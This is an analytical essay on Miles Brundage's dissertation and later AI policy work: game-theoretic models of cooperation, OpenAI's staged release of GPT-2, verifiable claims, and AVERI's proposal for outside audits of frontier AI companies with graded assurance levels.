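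This is close to what Brundage and colleagues expected about the scale of attacks, but it gives less support to their expectation of new kinds of attack. It is little evidence about their timing, because their five-year window closed in early 2023 and a rise in late 2026 doesn't show how much AI-assisted crime there was before. They also recommended extensive red teaming, in which an organization's own experts attack it to find its weaknesses, and the NCSC found that attackers were now using software designed for red teaming. The role of open models supports Brundage's concern about publication. The illegal resale of access suggests that keeping a model on the developer's own computers is only a partial solution.

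The warnings about disinformation are harder to check. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence campaigns whose accounts it had banned, so people clearly have used AI to spread disinformation. But the company can report only on campaigns it caught using its products, and a ban reveals little about whether a campaign persuaded anyone. Brundage and colleagues had themselves written that it was unclear how much political bots affect public opinion.

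This workshop also failed to foresee face-swapped pornography. These videos, known as deepfakes, began to spread in late 2017, early enough for the report to include a paragraph on them, and people soon used them as "revenge porn" against private individuals. The guest list may partly explain the failure. The specialties Brundage mentions are mostly about terrorism, weapons and hacking, and he notes that experts on online abuse contributed to the later decisions about GPT-2. Inviting such experts in 2017 would have been a modest step toward inclusion and might also have improved the group's anticipation.

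### An unfinished model of openness

In an agent-based model, a programmer gives simulated agents rules of behavior and watches what happens when they interact. Brundage and David Kristoffersson, who did much of the software engineering, built one to study how sharing research would affect the distribution of AI capabilities. Each agent was a developer with some capabilities that it could share, such as algorithms, and others that it couldn't easily share, such as money for hardware.

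They ran into difficulty almost immediately because nobody had worked out how sharing changes developers' capabilities. Suppose two developers have capabilities of 10 and 20 and share everything. Under the rule Brundage labels "Leader", everyone rises to the highest level that anyone shares, so both reach 20. Under "All", everyone rises to the sum, so both reach 30. He calls 30 naive, since developers already know many of the same things and can't absorb everything others publish. Under a third rule, each developer gains part of what the others share.

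A modeler can make openness look attractive or pointless by choosing between these rules. Under "Leader" the stronger developer gains nothing by sharing, while under "All" it gains 10 and its rival gains 20. Brundage measured the results partly with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. In this example, it is zero under both rules because the two developers end up equal, even though their combined capabilities are 40 under "Leader" and 60 under "All".

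The model also needed assumptions about how capabilities were distributed at the start, how fast research progressed and who shared with whom. It accumulated so many parameters that it was neither elegant nor clearly plausible. Capabilities often grew extremely fast, and programming errors sometimes added a developer's shared research back to its own total. Brundage had no data to rule out the bad versions, and he abandoned the model without drawing conclusions from it. He counts the failure as useful because it showed how little anyone understood about openness. That seems fair, though the example of the two developers shows much of the same thing without a computer model.

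### Is AI development a Stag Hunt?

Brundage found game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, more useful. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues had modeled a race in which developers skimp on safety to get ahead and everyone ends up worse off. Brundage interpreted this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. He proposed that competition between countries might instead be a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or either can settle for a hare alone. Cooperating is best for each player, but only if the other is likely enough to cooperate too.

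The payoffs look like this, with the row player's first:

| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | a, a | c, b |
| **Defect** | b, c | d, d |

Brundage writes that the theory predicts cooperation if a > b ≥ d > c. This is too strong, and he says soon afterward that a Stag Hunt yields no crisp prediction. Take hypothetical payoffs of a = 4, b = 3, d = 2 and c = 0. If both sides are cooperating, one that switches to defecting drops from 4 to 3. If both are defecting, one that switches to cooperating drops from 2 to 0. Neither side gains by switching alone, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the ordering of the payoffs doesn't determine which one the players reach.

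That depends on trust. If one side thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 4p on average and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Cooperating is therefore better only if p is above 2/3. If b rises to 5, cheating a cooperative rival becomes more rewarding than cooperating with it. Defecting is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for any probability. The game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting is better however much one side trusts the other.

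Which of the two games applies therefore depends on whether b is larger than a. Brundage suggests that it depends, roughly, on whether both sides do better if both cooperate. But that is also true in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since 4 each is better than 2 each in both versions of the example.

His reasons for hope relate more directly to b. Many countries can use the same AI at once, so one can gain without another losing. A country that falls behind might still be able to defend itself, depending on whether AI favors attack or defense. The competition also lasts a long time, so a country that cheats can expect others to retaliate. These points make a Stag Hunt possible without showing that countries are in one, and a government that cares mostly about staying ahead would put b well above a. Brundage's evidence that the framing helped is anecdotal, such as a researcher's comment that it had prompted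 different questions.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, extend the analysis to companies. For them, a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and it can do so while still competing on everything else. They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to one of the payoffs or to p, and in the invented example a change of one point in any payoff lowers the trust that cooperation requires by the same amount:

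| Factor | What it changes | Probability needed (2/3 before the change) |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | still 2/3, but p is more likely to exceed it |
| Shared upside | a rises from 4 to 5 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | c rises from 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | b falls from 3 to 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | d falls from 2 to 1 | 1/2 |

(The letters here are the dissertation's. Askell and colleagues swap b and c, and one of their footnotes then gets the direction of both backwards.)

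This is more useful than asking which game AI developers are playing because it focuses on what someone could change. Liability for accidents makes it less profitable to get ahead by cutting corners, which lowers b. Customers who pay more for safe products raise a. Shared downside is a more uncomfortable factor because it makes cooperation more likely only by making a failure to cooperate worse.

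Companies can also try to change the payoffs through self-regulation. Askell and colleagues point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects power plants. It has a better reputation than the chemical industry's equivalent, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can impose sanctions. If so, voluntary cooperation among AI companies may also need some outside enforcement.

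The paper acknowledges the model's limits. The model assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which may not be true in AI, and it treats cooperation as all or nothing. It also assumes that each company knows exactly what the other is doing. In reality, a company may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping a safety agreement, and a promise it can't check gives it little reason to raise its estimate of p.

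## Brundage's policy work at OpenAI and afterwards

Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018. The company's release of GPT-2 the following year was an early test of the dissertation's emphasis on publication norms, and he helped conduct it. He writes about the release as a participant, and discloses that he co-wrote the post announcing the model and was second author of the company's main report on its release.

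### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model, a system that learns to predict what comes next in a piece of text. OpenAI's announcement listed uses such as writing assistants and better speech recognition, and misuses including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts and phishing. The company published only the smallest version at first. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it adjusts during training. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what followed.

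| 2019 | Size released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help researchers build detectors |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detection model |

Brundage notes that releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI evidence from the smaller versions and also kept its options open, because nobody can take back a published model.

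Some of that evidence came from outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI was more willing to release the largest version because it scored only slightly higher than the one before. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for their own ideologies.

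OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2. It found people discussing misuse online but no strong evidence that anyone was doing it. Those people seemed to have little technical skill, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion. If so, the publicity about withholding GPT-2 also drew attention to its harmful uses. OpenAI could learn little about more capable groups, such as intelligence agencies, by watching public forums.

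The detection model recognized about 95% of the largest version's text, which Solaiman and colleagues considered too low to rely on alone. To take an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector also mislabels 5% of human posts. It would catch 95 machine-written posts but also flag 495 human ones, so only about one in six flagged posts would be machine-written.

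Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger, perhaps for publicity, and of making its results impossible to check. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is sympathetic to the complaint about checking. But it reports that two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modeling replicated GPT-2 in August 2019, and that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. These replications weaken the complaint that secrecy blocked research, but also the case for secrecy, since a determined propagandist could have hired people with similar skills.

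OpenAI had anticipated part of this. In its announcement, it acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but said that waiting would limit how many organizations did so at first and give the field time to discuss publication. It also said it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI's studies of credibility and propaganda partly answer the charge of hype by showing that the listed misuses were feasible. But feasible misuse is not necessarily common, and OpenAI never observed the harm it had feared. The evidence does not show whether this was because the danger was small, the delay helped or the monitoring missed something.

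The delay did give developers time to talk. OpenAI discussed language models with Facebook, Salesforce, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and began urging developers to notify one another before publishing similar systems. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington then used a staged release for their own model, GROVER, giving researchers access before the general public. Brundage treats this as a sign that norms were changing, which seems reasonable, although the change was modest, since a few organizations had adopted the practice for a few months.

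Once OpenAI released the largest version, it could no longer control the model. Brundage observes that a free public website was running it less than an hour later. A staged release can also fail before its final stage. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the model's weights (its trained parameters) leaked 12 days later.

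As of December 2026, the most capable public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access to them but don't publish their weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. American companies publish weights too, including OpenAI, which released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Neither approach is much like the staged release of GPT-2, because closed developers never reach the final stage of publishing the weights, and developers that publish their best weights right away skip the earlier stages. Keeping models closed gives society time to prepare only until an open-weight model catches up.

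### Promises that others can check

A company is more likely to hold back if it can tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Four months after the dissertation, Brundage, Avin and colleagues addressed this in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable claims that others can test against evidence. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to qualify, but a company's claim that it used no more than a stated amount of computing power to train a model would qualify if outsiders could measure how much it used.

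They proposed ten mechanisms for producing such evidence. Some are institutional, such as outside audits, red teaming, rewards for people who report flaws, and shared records of AI incidents. Others are technical, such as logs of how a developer built a system, secure chips, and precise measurement of computing power. But checks can reveal that a company is cutting corners, so companies that do this have less reason to volunteer for them.

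Some of these ideas had come up in the June 2017 scenario workshop. In their notes, participants mentioned trusted third parties that could mediate conflicts between states, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The problem of proving compliance without giving away secrets recurs throughout Brundage's later work.

At OpenAI, Brundage rose from research scientist to head of policy research and then senior adviser for AGI readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things people can. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024), he says his teams started the company's external red teaming program and led work on its first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested it. This work gave outsiders more to check, although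 the company still controlled the process.

He gives three related reasons for leaving:

- He had too little time for research he considered important, and OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him.
- He wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from a company with a financial stake in them.
- He had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought the company needed to do, and expected to be more effective outside it in preparing the rest of the world.

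Brundage's complaint about publishing is consistent with his years of arguing that AI developers should think harder before they publish, because withholding a model that criminals could use is different from limiting criticism or policy research. He also accepted that companies could reasonably impose some limits, and had helped write OpenAI's. But the episode exposes a risk in asking companies to manage publication, because they can use the same review process to protect both the public and their own reputation. Fortune (2024) noted a related case, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company.

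Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he treated whether OpenAI and the world were on track to be ready in time as a separate question. When he left, OpenAI split his team up among other groups. Obsolete's *End of an Era* took his departure as another sign that the old OpenAI was dead. Brundage himself was less critical. He still recommended the company as a place to work and praised recent additions to its board.

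### "CERN for AI" and the argument over GPT-2

Brundage still thought international cooperation was essential. He argued that even if Western countries stayed ahead of China, autocratic countries had enough computing power and technical skill to build very sophisticated systems. He wanted Western governments and researchers to find ways to show that their AI did not threaten the safety of other countries or the stability of those countries' regimes. This proposal closely resembles the dissertation's argument that countries need credible ways to signal their intentions.

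In the same post he criticized existing proposals for handling international competition, and gave "CERN for AI" as an example of one too vague to judge. The phrase, which he had used in the dissertation, refers to the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and run together. He then tried to make the idea more precise in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, which proposes merging the leading AI efforts into one project that would be highly secure, safe and transparent.

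A merger would go further than the cooperation Brundage had analyzed with Askell and Hadfield, in which companies keep up safety standards while competing on everything else. Members of a single leading project would have no rival to beat by cutting corners. They would still need to detect secret projects, so the proposal depends on the kind of verification that ordinary agreements require. A merger would also concentrate power, a problem Brundage had raised in his departure post, where he asked how to weigh the benefits of decentralized development against those of pooling scarce safety and security talent. One idea he floated was to let several countries veto large uses of computing power, though he thought this might be difficult to carry out.

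In March 2025, Brundage publicly objected to OpenAI's new account of its approach to safety, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. The account presented OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 as excessive for the model's apparent power and as the product of an older view that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Brundage maintained that OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared what it learned, as its current philosophy recommends. He also worried that the company was treating concerns as alarmist unless someone could prove that danger was imminent.

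The 2019 announcement supports him on the motive. It warned about fake news, impersonation and spam, none of which requires a sudden jump to AGI. It is harder to settle whether the caution was excessive. Brundage conceded that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but argued that OpenAI could not have known this at the time. It is fair to judge the decision by what OpenAI could have known, but that leaves open how much evidence of danger should justify a delay, as does the dissertation.

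### Auditing the companies

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026 and promotes outside audits of leading AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out AVERI's aims most fully. It defines frontier AI auditing as outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information.

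They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social problems such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and how it uses models internally before release. This scope goes beyond the dissertation's emphasis on publication and would include cases like the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

Because audits vary in how much they can establish, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

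| Level | What the audit offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader view of its risks | The near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
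| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and wider coverage of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, a favorable report could accurately describe everything the auditor saw and still omit something the company had concealed. Conclusions can also go out of date within days because companies keep changing their models and software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change.

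Hiring an outside auditor therefore guarantees little by itself, because a company could allow only a brief check of one product. An audit's value depends largely on what the auditor may see, how long the work lasts and who decides what to publish. Brundage and colleagues also consider it critical that auditors have meaningful standards to apply and that companies have strong incentives to meet them.

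Critics worry that audits will reassure people without making anything safer. Goodman and Trehu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) warns that badly specified audits can lend credibility to harmful systems. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise and want auditors to choose their own tests rather than confirm the results of tests the company chose.

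Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. The proposed safeguards include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors, and other ways of paying for audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage also suggests a body that could fine AI auditors or withdraw their accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American financial auditors. That board's history is also a warning, because the United States created it only after auditing had failed to prevent the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere.

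AVERI also has ties to the AI industry. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and current and former employees of leading AI companies, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models. Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of its money. Several co-authors of the auditing paper work for organizations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits, so some of the people designing the new profession would also practice it. These ties don't make the proposal wrong, and AVERI does not intend to become a regular auditor itself.

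Companies may also object to the cost and to sharing secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. They admit that higher assurance will cost more and that automation will remove only some of the expense. They want incentives that reach every leading developer, including those abroad, because otherwise a company could gain by avoiding scrutiny that its rivals accept.

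### What came of the dissertation

In his own accounts of his later work, Brundage gives the dissertation little credit. When he announced AVERI, he traced it to 14 years of thinking about AI policy and to his experience at OpenAI. He also pointed to an earlier co-written paper that proposed outside audits and connected them to an AI arms race, but he didn't mention the dissertation. His post about leaving OpenAI mentions the doctorate only as part of his career history. His later work clearly resembles the dissertation in some ways, such as its concern with trust between rivals and its comparison of AI with electricity. But he was developing the same ideas in other papers around the time of the dissertation, so the resemblances cannot show that it was the source.

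There is clearer evidence that later work used the GPT-2 report. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI, still cites it, although Solaiman worked on both documents.

OpenAI's influence on the dissertation is easier to document. After his committee had approved it, Brundage added all the material on GPT-2 and the discussion of the 2019 paper on cooperation. He had already raised the question of openness in the malicious use report, and OpenAI gave him a detailed example in which his employer had followed the course he was recommending.

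The dissertation ends with two recommendations for governments, companies and trade groups. The first is to search systematically for socially valuable uses of AI. Brundage observed that AI had no equivalent of GiveWell, which analyzes charities for donors. He wanted governments and other investors to identify promising uses, ask the people affected about possible harms, and support the best ones even if they were unlikely to make a profit. He followed the policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson in thinking that technological solutions were most plausible where a working technical core already existed, as it did for many uses of AI on smartphones.

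In 2024 he still found "AI for good" well-intentioned but inefficient. He blamed a shortage of technical expertise in governments and civil society, and too little analysis of which problems markets would solve on their own and when a specialized system was better than a general one. He also gave people worried about AI's risks a reason to care about beneficial uses, which might convince competitors that they had common interests and could make society more resilient. But AVERI supports beneficial uses only indirectly. Audits might give hospitals or banks the confidence to use AI, which helps with products that someone already wants to sell, but they do little for valuable uses that nobody expects to be profitable.

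The second recommendation is to make AI governance much more democratic. Brundage warned that if only a small group used his methods, "group-think and elitism will predominate", and that the benefits would go to that group, as they had when oil companies first took up scenario planning. He has continued to call for robust public discussion, but his main project relies on experts examining confidential information, and the public often receives a summary or a redacted report. That could help people hold companies to account, but it gives them no say in which risks the auditors examine or what standards the auditors apply. The work AVERI announced at its launch includes technical tools, pilot audits and policy proposals, but nothing like the NASA forums Brundage had held up as a model.
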